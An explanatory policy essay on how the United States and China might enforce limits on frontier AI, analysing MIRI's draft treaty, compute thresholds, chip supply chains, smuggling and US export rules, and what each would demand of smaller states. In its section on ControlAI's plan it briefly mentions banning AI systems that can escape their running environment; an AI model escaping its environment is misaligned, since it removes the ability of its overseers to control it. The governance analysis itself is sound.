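# Great-Power Enforcement of Limits on AI and the Interests of Smaller States

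## What would it mean for a few powers to enforce limits on AI?

Under great-power enforcement of limits on AI, a few strong states (the enforcing powers), above all the United States and China, would limit the development of the most capable AI systems and compel the rest of the world to comply. A policed state is one that is subject to this enforcement but does not control how it is carried out. Interest in the idea comes mainly from people who think AI companies may soon build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, before anyone knows how to control it. A resulting disaster would spread beyond the country that caused it, so they want a limit that applies to every country, including those that never agreed to one.

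As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits how powerful an AI system a state or company may build. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), finds that most existing efforts stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and describes binding coordination as "close to impossible" under present conditions. The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but this doesn't commit either country to a limit. On 2 December, Fauchet (2026) argued in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* for a global agreement that had yet to be negotiated.

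### What a limit would measure

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Because those systems keep changing, the term is hard to write into a rule, so many proposals regulate the amount of computation used in training. This is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps records on AI models, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (a 2 followed by 25 zeros). Its more speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶.

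A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose training runs exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, but it does not forbid those runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, wants an international halt to superintelligence. Its draft text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP upwards.

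Training computation is a rough measure of an AI system's capability, and it becomes less accurate over time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, used about a quarter of the training computation of GPT-4, yet it scores well above GPT-4 on Epoch's index of overall capability (roughly 140 against 126). Systems would therefore keep improving under a fixed limit on training computation unless someone kept lowering the limit or also restricted research into better methods.

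The alternative is to name the forbidden abilities directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common capability limits and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor how AI behaves. Fauchet supports this but asks who would do the measuring and testing. That work would be difficult because, although an inspector can estimate a training run's FLOP in advance from the number of chips and how long they will run, nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it has been trained.

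Whichever unit the rule uses, someone has to set the limit and decide when to change it. Someone has to verify compliance by counting chips, inspecting data centres and interviewing researchers. And someone has to enforce the limit against a state or company that exceeds it, by refusing to sell it chips, imposing sanctions or, at the extreme, using force. These jobs call for different kinds of power. A panel of scientists could recommend a threshold. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay that was a runner-up in the annual contest of the journal China Focus, puts frontier work in perhaps two dozen organisations across the United States and China, few enough that an inspectorate with a modest budget might be able to check them. Enforcement takes large markets, control over supplies or armed forces. States that have these will probably want a say in setting and verifying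 the limit too, and MIRI's draft gives them one.

### Why third countries matter

If a limit binds only the leading developers, those in non-parties, the states that have not joined the agreement, can carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but everyone else continued, the next closest developer would likely catch up in a couple of years. They add that nobody knows how far the present frontier is from superintelligence, so catching up with today's leaders is not the same as reaching the superintelligence they fear.

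A country can also undermine a limit without trying to develop frontier AI. In a separate post, MIRI describes how a member state might quietly move forbidden research to a place that nobody monitors. The pool of people who can advance frontier AI is small, so even a few emigrating could matter. Laboratories outside the agreement might find more efficient training methods, which would let a future violator use a smaller, less visible set of chips. Firms outside the agreement can also undercut firms that bear the cost of compliance, which gives the complying firms a reason to lobby their own governments against joining. A government that suspects a rogue project, and doubts that anyone can stop it, may decide to abandon the limit and race.

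Of the two estimates, the six-month figure is well supported. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, an 80,000 Hours podcast transcript, gives about six and a half months. The gap may be widening, according to the most recent report, from late November. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months, as export controls hinder Chinese developers and American companies crack down on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

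The race looks closer when measured by test scores. According to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026), Stanford University's annual AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 percent apart. The other estimates are differences in time, and both can be true because a follower may need months to close a small gap in scores.

A better objection to the six-month figure is that China's speed comes partly from having someone to follow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation reduces that lead by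 about half. The analysis concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to learn from. If the United States slowed down, its followers would have fewer new models to copy, so it might be able to regulate on its own without losing its lead.

That is a serious argument for a partial slowdown, but a much weaker one for the decades-long halt that MIRI has in mind. Any follower that keeps making progress at all will eventually pass a leader that has stopped.

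The estimate of a couple of years is much less certain. Epoch's comparison covers only the United States and China, but its table includes some French models, and one of them suggests a shorter lag. Mistral Medium 3, which the Paris company Mistral released in May 2025, scored about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic had released six and a half months earlier. But this is only one model from 2025, and its score has a wide margin of error. Mistral also had leaders to learn from, as the Chinese companies did, and *Who is winning the AI race*, from the European policy think tank CEPA, points out that European computing still depends on the big American cloud companies. Two years looks plausible if a joint US–China halt also cut third countries off from that computing power, but it may be too long if they kept access.

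Several countries besides France could be next in line. Canada has Cohere, and Germany has Aleph Alpha and Soofi, a model built at the Fraunhofer research institutes. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) adds South Korea's Naver and the United Arab Emirates' Falcon models. Britain is a partial case because Epoch credits Google DeepMind's models jointly to the United States and the United Kingdom. None of the others is at the frontier, and some are not aiming for it. Naver builds for the Korean market, and the Falcon models are mainly for Arabic and for smaller devices. In this debate, a smaller state is any state outside the enforcing group, however rich. These countries are middle powers, meaning smaller states with enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to affect the outcome.

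States that train no AI models also matter, because many developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI finds that the best of these have lagged the best closed models by only four months on average since January 2026. A limit on future training would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

### Four ways to organise enforcement

A concert is a small group of great powers that consult and act jointly to manage international order. The name comes from the Concert of Europe, the consultation system that the European powers set up after the Napoleonic Wars. A clear example for AI is the council in MIRI's draft, which would start with only the United States and China as members and could admit others later.

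In a sphere of influence, one great power claims control over a region or group of states, and the others largely accept the claim. The great powers then need to agree on little beyond which states each is responsible for. In a hypothetical case, Washington would deal with any forbidden data centre in Mexico and Beijing with any in Laos, and neither would interfere with the other.

A single dominant enforcer would impose the limit alone. American export controls are a partial example. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* describes how the United States restricts China's access to high-end chips while licensing some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors. The United States is trying to keep its lead and has put no cap on its own companies. But a country outside the arrangement would face a similar situation, with another government deciding how much advanced computing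 hardware it may buy.

A universal institution would be open to every state and give each a voice. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for something like this at a summit in Barbados. Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations* dates his request to 23 November 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that he wanted member states to create a multilateral framework with independent oversight by the following year. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

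Real schemes can mix these. MIRI's draft seeks the membership of nearly every country and leaves the main decisions to two.

### Symmetric and one-sided limits

A limit can be symmetric, binding the enforcing powers as tightly as everyone else, or one-sided, binding the policed states while leaving the enforcing powers free to continue. Any of the four arrangements could in principle enforce either kind, so you can't tell which states a limit restrains just from knowing who enforces it.

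Under a one-sided limit, a policed state gives up a technology that the enforcing powers keep and might one day use against it. If the danger is a system that escapes human control, a one-sided limit also protects that state less than a symmetric one would, because an exempt superpower can still build such a system. A symmetric limit would require more of the great powers, and the evidence so far suggests they do not want one. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can choose to regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes.

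The main rule in MIRI's draft would hold American and Chinese training runs to the same computation limit as everyone else's. But it could still preserve the advantage of countries that already have powerful models, because the draft would allow existing AI to stay in use. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took about 500 times more computation than the draft would allow for any new model, so a country without a model of that scale could not train one.

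The best-known one-sided limit is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, because only they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member renounces nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. In return, these states keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and all members, including the five, undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The IAEA cannot force a state to comply, but it can report violations to the UN Security Council, where the same five states hold vetoes. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

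MIRI treats the NPT's level of membership as the minimum to aim for. Many governments that would have to join see the precedent differently. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation worked on the UN's Global Digital Compact negotiations. She told Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that developing countries had asked whether talk of AI safety was a way to deny them access, and that some suspected another non-proliferation treaty was in the making.

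## What would a US–China-led agreement require of other states?

The most detailed answer so far is the MIRI draft, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. Each of its 15 articles has notes on the reasons for it and on similar provisions in older treaties. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues call its numbers best guesses. But it is specific enough to work out what would happen to a country that joined, refused to join, or joined and later left.

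### Who decides

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would set policy and the budget. It would also appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, review training runs and keep a list of approved training methods. The council could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

Other members would have a much smaller role. The council could invite some of them to join its discussions without a vote, and each would send a representative to the Technical Body's research division. They could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore their suggestions, and an amendment would take effect as soon as the council's members agreed on it. A country that joined would therefore be accepting whatever rules the US and China later agreed on, and its only formal way to avoid them would be to withdraw.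 The council members would pay the regular budget, so membership would cost other countries little.

The consensus rule would also let the United States and China, the two countries with vetoes, block inspections of their own sites. Any member could accuse another of a violation and request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. But the council would have to approve the visit unanimously, and the draft makes no exception for a council member that is itself under suspicion. The United States and China could still monitor each other through their intelligence agencies, and the draft entitles both to everything the Technical Body learns, but most smaller states lack comparable sources of information.

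A treaty could set the same limits under a much broader council. An earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose warning about superintelligence is the starting point for MIRI's draft. The earlier draft would create a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members from different regions. Most decisions would need only a majority. An assembly with one vote per country would set overall policy, and a single country could block an amendment. Yet the two drafts have nearly identical articles on non-parties, the use of force and withdrawal. MIRI's later draft therefore gives smaller states less power without much reducing their obligations.

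Scher and colleagues defend the small council mainly by arguing that it reflects where power already lies. No agreement could work without the two countries that lead in AI, and neither is likely to let others decide whether its rival is cheating. They also argue that rules can change faster when fewer states have to agree. This second argument is weaker than the first, since two rivals with vetoes can deadlock. Under the earlier draft, the council would vote on a technical change if it could not reach consensus within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues expect that the council might admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI, but MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes its membership as the United States and China "initially and perhaps ultimately".

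### What the limits cover

The draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is low by recent standards. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as much. Training runs between 10²² FLOP and the ceiling would need approval, and countries would not have to report smaller ones. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, so that people could keep using them but not make major changes. The Technical Body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, subject to the council's veto.

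To check these limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Under the draft, any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. They would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP but two years to perform 10²⁴, so a few small clusters that inspectors missed would not be much use for prohibited training.

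That calculation holds only if training methods do not improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a developer would need only about 10²² FLOP to reach a capability level that takes 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore restricts research into better AI chips, better training methods for general-purpose AI, and training spread across many sites. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish research on the prohibited list. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

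### A country that joins

Two hypothetical middle powers, Arvenia and Belmar, have the same computing resources. Each has a commercial data centre with 12,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day. Both countries also have a national laboratory with 500 H100-equivalents, several university departments with 40 each, and a company that trains language models.

When Arvenia joins, domestic officials and international inspectors go to the data centre on the first day, under a timetable in the draft's appendix, to make sure that no chips leave. The centre can stay where it is and remain privately owned. The laboratory and the universities have to move their chips to a larger monitored site, although they still own them and can use them remotely. Arvenia must submit a register of all these chips, with their locations and serial numbers, within 120 days and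 update it every 90 days after that. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, because the appendix allows about two years for tracking down the smallest clusters.

Monitoring then becomes permanent. Inspectors may work on site, install tamper-proof cameras and measure the chips' power use. The Technical Body could also require hardware that lets the council switch chips off remotely if it cannot verify compliance. If no available method can rule out prohibited use, the chips must stay off. Arvenia's military and intelligence services could negotiate less intrusive checks on their own facilities.

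To train a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the legal maximum, Arvenia's company must submit its code and data and use only approved methods. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be present in person and approve the run in writing. Either can refuse, and the article does not limit their reasons. An American company would also need a Chinese inspector's signature. Arvenia has no equivalent say over American and Chinese training runs, although it faces the same danger if one of them goes wrong.

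Arvenia must also set up or empower an agency that tracks researchers working near the restricted areas and penalises violations. American and Chinese officials may interview researchers, with Arvenian officials watching to prevent misconduct, and may place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, which they think is few enough for governments to track a significant share of them.

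If another member suspects Arvenia of cheating, Arvenia has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then order more monitoring, demand that Arvenia give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

In return, Arvenia can keep its chips, run existing models and buy new chips from other members with a presumption of approval. Buying chipmaking machines is harder because it requires a unanimous council decision, based on the risk that the buyer will divert them or leave the agreement. MIRI also proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, along with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. This might be the most attractive part of the offer for a state with few chips. But although the draft sets out members' obligations in detail, none of its 15 articles obliges anyone to provide this support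 or to defend a member against attack.

### A country that refuses

If Belmar stays out of the agreement, members must refuse by default to sell it AI chips or the equipment to make them. They also need authorisation to sell it any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. If the Technical Body were strict about authorisation, the damage would extend well beyond Belmar's AI industry. MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from non-parties and restricting raw materials for their AI supply chains.

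Belmar's company could still rent computing power from data centres in member states, under supervision, unless the members banned that too. Its own chips would wear out or become obsolete within a few years. Hiring abroad would be difficult, because members would have to stop their citizens from helping with prohibited research anywhere. MIRI wants researchers who move to a non-party to know that they risk arrest.

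Article I requires members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against the development of superintelligence in non-parties. Arvenia can satisfy this by not impeding such measures against its neighbour, although it must apply the export controls. Another article encourages, but does not require, members to help gather intelligence on non-parties.

Now suppose Belmar's company trains a model about the size of DeepSeek-V3 for use in Belmar's own language. A definition near the start of the draft treats any unauthorised AI development that exceeds the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer wants. Belmar never accepted those limits, but Article XII applies to non-parties as well as members.

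That article permits what the draft calls protective actions, up to military force, against a project heading for superintelligence. A member needs "credible evidence" to act, and the action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, governments should first try other means, such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If Belmar carried on, a member could sabotage the project through cyber operations, seize the chips, or bomb the data centre.

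The attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical", and it may not use the operation to change Belmar's government or annex its territory. It must end the action once the coalition certifies that the project has stopped, Belmar verifiably gives up or destroys the hardware, or the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed.

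Members can act without the council's prior permission. The council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise an unjustified one, but the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. Arvenia has promised not to answer a "measured" protective action with sanctions or reprisals. Since members can also be targets, this promise would apply even if the target were Arvenia's own data centre.

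It is less clear what Belmar would risk if it trained nothing new and only ran existing models on its old chips. Article XII requires evidence that a state is working towards superintelligence, and the automatic presumption covers training that exceeds the limits, not possession of hardware. But in their notes on chip production, Scher and colleagues describe the ability to possess chips "without a protective response from other states" as an incentive to join. This suggests that an unmonitored data centre alone might provoke a response. A government deciding whether to sign would need to know which reading the enforcing powers intended.

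### A member that leaves

Arvenia could withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, a condition the draft borrows from existing arms-control treaties. During those 12 months, it would have to send every cluster above the 16-chip limit, and any advanced chipmaking equipment, to a place abroad that the council approved, or make them permanently unusable. After withdrawing, it would still be subject to protective actions as a non-party if it resumed dangerous work.

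Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes further than the withdrawal rules they found in earlier treaties, such as the 90 days' notice required by the Chemical Weapons Convention. They want to reduce the chance that other countries would have to take protective actions against a country that leaves. In their notes on chip production, they also worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. Without such a rule, a country could use membership to gain the capacity that the agreement exists to control.

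But the rule also makes joining riskier. After leaving, Arvenia would have no large clusters, while Belmar, which never signed, might still have its original 12,000 chips. A government that expected the council to change the terms later might prefer to stay out.

The rule would be hardest to apply to the United States or China. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two could fit each other's data centres with switches that permanently shut down the chips, or place important computing infrastructure in other countries, which could confiscate it if its owner withdrew from the agreement. The draft includes neither idea.

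### Could the coalition absorb or suppress everyone else?

Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by the United States and China, if it were very concerned about superintelligence, could bring other potential developers into the agreement or suppress their work enough to remove the threat. Their claim depends heavily on that concern, and they concede that neither government was concerned enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They expect other countries to join largely because those countries also come to understand the danger.

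MIRI relies on economic pressure to bring in countries that remain unconvinced. It argues that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with, and technology from, the United States, China or both. This dependence is good evidence that the two powers have leverage, but weaker evidence of how other governments would respond to it. Neither MIRI nor Scher and colleagues examine what any particular government would accept, and a country might bear considerable losses to avoid foreign control over a technology it considered vital.

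Their best evidence is that a few companies dominate the supply chain for AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them, and three companies in South Korea and the United States dominate the specialised memory. Each of these is a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain controlled by so few firms or states that they can deny it to others. An outsider would struggle to reproduce the whole chain, but it is less clear whether denying chips to a determined state would stop it.

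Several of these chokepoints lie outside the two countries on the council. MIRI describes Taiwan and the Netherlands as necessary players, yet the draft reserves no seat for either. Taiwan might not be a formal member. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could instead declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it does with the NPT. The coalition would therefore need some smaller states to cooperate before it could suppress development in others.

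The historical evidence is weaker. MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world deals with states that seek dangerous technology in defiance of international norms. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, as Scher and colleagues note. The repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme shows that some states will act against such a programme, but not that one attack is enough to stop it. Scher and colleagues say that their precedents show a measure can be put into practice, not that it will work. They also think the agreement must not fail even once, so the claim about suppression remains largely unproven.

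### Leaving enforcement to national regulators

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would leave more of the policing to each country. The first of its three phases, Phase 0, is meant to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. Like MIRI's draft, it uses training computation to decide which developers need approval. It would also forbid some kinds of AI, such as systems that improve other AI systems or can escape the environment they run in. A treaty would commit governments to these rules, and a politically independent regulator in each country would enforce them. The regulator could stop a training run, revoke a licence, prosecute staff or, in extreme cases, dissolve a company.

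Under this arrangement, Arvenia's own regulator would decide whether its company could train a model, without needing American and Chinese signatures. But Arvenia would have to trust regulators everywhere else, which would be difficult in China's case. Chinese regulators work within a one-party system and may not be able to resist leaders who regard a laboratory as a national asset. Local governments, which do much of the enforcement, also have reasons to protect successful companies. During China's air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A laboratory might also train parts of a model separately, each below the licensing limit, and combine them afterwards.

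An AI treaty may do better to require technical competence and access for foreign inspectors than political independence. The IAEA already inspects civilian nuclear sites in China alongside agencies that belong to Party-led ministries, and that system has a fairly good reputation because outsiders can verify the results. MIRI's draft goes in this direction. Its American inspectors on site would be harder for a local official to mislead than a distant regulator would be.

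Foreign inspectors would not help much if China's national government decided to abandon the agreement. At present, China has reasons to preserve its access to foreign chips and markets. If it learned to make advanced chips at scale, it would have less to lose by leaving. Under MIRI's rules, it could also veto any penalty while it remained a member. The United States already has less to lose by leaving than China does, because it depends less on Chinese technology.

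## Can control of chips and computing access stop a state that refuses?

Belmar has 12,000 AI chips and has refused to join. The least violent way to restrain it would be to stop selling it chips and renting it computing power. Whether that would work depends partly on who else could supply Belmar and how many chips it would need.

### Who controls each stage of chipmaking

An AI chip starts as a design, usually Nvidia's. China's main alternative is Huawei, whose Ascend chips are well behind. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists the Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, at 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, half the figure it gives for Nvidia's H200, a chip from 2023. Manufacturers calculate these peak speeds in different ways, so the real gap may be smaller. Huawei compensates by connecting thousands of chips into one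 system, which uses much more electricity.

A factory then has to make the chip. MIRI notes that TSMC makes its AI processors at only a couple of plants, using 4-to-6-nanometre processes. (A smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area.) SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, has struggled to increase its output of 7-nanometre chips.

The most advanced factories need ASML's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Chinese chipmakers lack these machines, so they have to use older ones and build up the finest patterns in several passes. CXMT, China's biggest producer of ordinary working memory, says it can make features about 12 nanometres across this way. But each extra pass raises the cost and the chance of a defect.

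The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked so that data can move quickly. The United States has barred the three dominant makers, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, from selling it to China since December 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), no Chinese company can yet make this memory in volume. CXMT has sent samples of a recent generation to Chinese chip designers and plans limited production by the end of 2026. Only about 20 to 30 percent of its output works, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix, though these figures rest largely on anonymous reporting. Huawei already sells an AI card with high-bandwidth memory of its own design, but it won't say who makes the memory.

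China is therefore making progress at every stage except, as far as outsiders can tell, extreme ultraviolet lithography. Its domestic AI chip market is worth $50 billion, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, yet it still cannot supply itself. Belmar would start with far less. MIRI says that if a coalition included China, the United States and their close allies, it would be "virtually impossible" for an outside country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. MIRI is arguing for its own proposal, but China's experience supports this claim, at least for the next several years.

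### How few chips would be enough?

The length of a training run is the total FLOP it needs, divided by the FLOP that the chips actually perform each second. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak. In practice, chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of this. A thousand H100s would then take about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft. Sixteen of them, the most that the draft would leave unmonitored, would take about five years. (The figure of two years given earlier for 16 chips assumes that each performs a full 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second.)

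On the same assumptions, Belmar's 12,000 chips would reach the ceiling in about two and a half days. Refusing to sell Belmar more chips would not prevent this.

Sixteen chips look harmless by comparison only if training methods do not improve. The threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite would cut the computation needed by a factor of 27 in three years. Sixteen chips could then train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴-FLOP models in about 67 days. If the computation needed fell sixfold each year, then after two years they could do it in about 50 days.

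The true rate is uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months, or falling a little less than threefold a year. Their 95 percent confidence interval ran from five to 14 months, or about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Their data ended in 2023, but a newer model allows a crude check. Training computation fell fourfold from GPT-4 to gpt-oss-120b in about two and a half years, or about 1.8-fold a year. The rate for equal performance should be higher, since gpt-oss-120b is the better model. Threefold a year is still a reasonable central guess. Sixfold is slightly above the top of Epoch's range, so it is better treated as a bad case than as a forecast.

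A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP is also far below the frontier. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation. A run that size would take a thousand H100s about 40 years, and Belmar's 12,000 a little over three years. But if the computation needed to match Grok 4 fell by a factor of three each year, then after three years Belmar could do it in about 45 days. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would require, so the enforcing powers could not be sure how much time they had.

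Belmar's chips would gradually fail, and MIRI counts on this to shrink the stock outside the coalition. But better training methods could easily outpace the failures. Suppose that each year Belmar lost a quarter of its chips and the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds. The remaining chips could still do more than twice as much useful training as the year before.

This is the main reason to restrict research as well as hardware. If restrictions slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, it would take about eight years, instead of three, before sixteen chips needed only 67 days. The restrictions would not bind Belmar, but its researchers would have fewer foreign papers to learn from, fewer foreign colleagues to hire, and few chips for experiments. MIRI thinks a state with little computing power would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

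That seems plausible, because the rates measured so far come from an industry with enormous computing power and thousands of researchers. But nobody has seen what happens to algorithmic progress when most of the world tries to stop it. A ban on research is also harder to enforce than a ban on chip sales, because a research result can fit in an email and governments can't take it back once it is public.

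### Smuggled chips and copied models

The best evidence about evasion comes from American controls on chip sales to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to rely on the cases that come to light and on reports from traders and sellers.

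Even the low end could be enough to break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, since a single developer with 10,000 H100s could reach it in about three days. A smaller state would probably find smuggling harder than China has, because it would have fewer companies trading in chips and less money to attract smugglers, but it would also need far fewer chips. Stopping 99 percent of a flow of 140,000 chips would still let 1,400 through.

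A state could also download an open-weight model and train it further, which usually takes much less computation than training a new one. Sixteen H100s could reach the draft's separate limit for such work, 10²³ FLOP, in about six months, and 1,000 could reach it in three days. Chip controls would slow this training but would not remove the head start that the downloaded model provides.

Distillation also helps a follower, but it requires continued access to the better model, which the model's owner can try to cut off. The suspension of foreign access to Anthropic models in June 2026 shows that whole countries can lose access. If everyone else stopped building better models, distillation could take Belmar no further than the best existing ones.

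Instead of smuggling chips, Chinese companies can also rent ones that stay in another country. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. American officials suspect that the company also diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China in violation of export controls. The rentals are harder to police than the alleged diversion because no chip has to cross a border. The United States has tried to deal with both by controlling what other countries may buy.

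### How the United States has ranked other countries

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes how the rule divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would have had almost unrestricted access to American chips, while adversaries such as China would have remained almost completely cut off. Most other countries were in the second tier, and each could have imported roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027.

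A second-tier country could double its allowance by reaching an agreement with Washington. Its companies could exceed the national cap if they met American security requirements and promised not to use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance. Large American cloud companies could build abroad too, but they had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one second-tier country.

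The second tier included India and many members of NATO. Carnegie's commentary warned that these countries might see the rule as coercion, although few of them planned data centres big enough to reach the cap. Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. Industry critics argued that second-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers, but Biden officials replied that China had no chips to spare.

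The Trump administration never enforced the rule. In May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, it announced the rule's withdrawal in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The announcement came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls.

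The cap would have been useless for enforcing a limit like MIRI's because, on the assumptions above, 50,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours. They would need more than nine months to train a model on the scale of Grok 4, so the cap would have been much better at keeping second-tier countries behind the frontier. That was closer to its purpose, which was to keep the most powerful clusters in the United States and allied countries.

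The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. It also requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from listed countries. The list includes 22 countries, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the rule adds Macau. A data centre that already has such customers must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing future supplies.

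The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Chinese company that rented slightly less could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days, but a run on the scale of Grok 4 would take it more than 50 years. It could not easily avoid the threshold by splitting the run between sites, because the rule counts connected data centres together. The threshold would therefore be a strict barrier to frontier training but would do little to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

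The rule also creates a new ranking, though without national caps. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need American licences for advanced chips because BIS considers them more likely to let chips reach China or other barred buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates in this group, with an exception for approved companies. Buyers with headquarters in the United States don't need a licence to send chips to the first five countries if their suppliers file monthly reports. So an American company can build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

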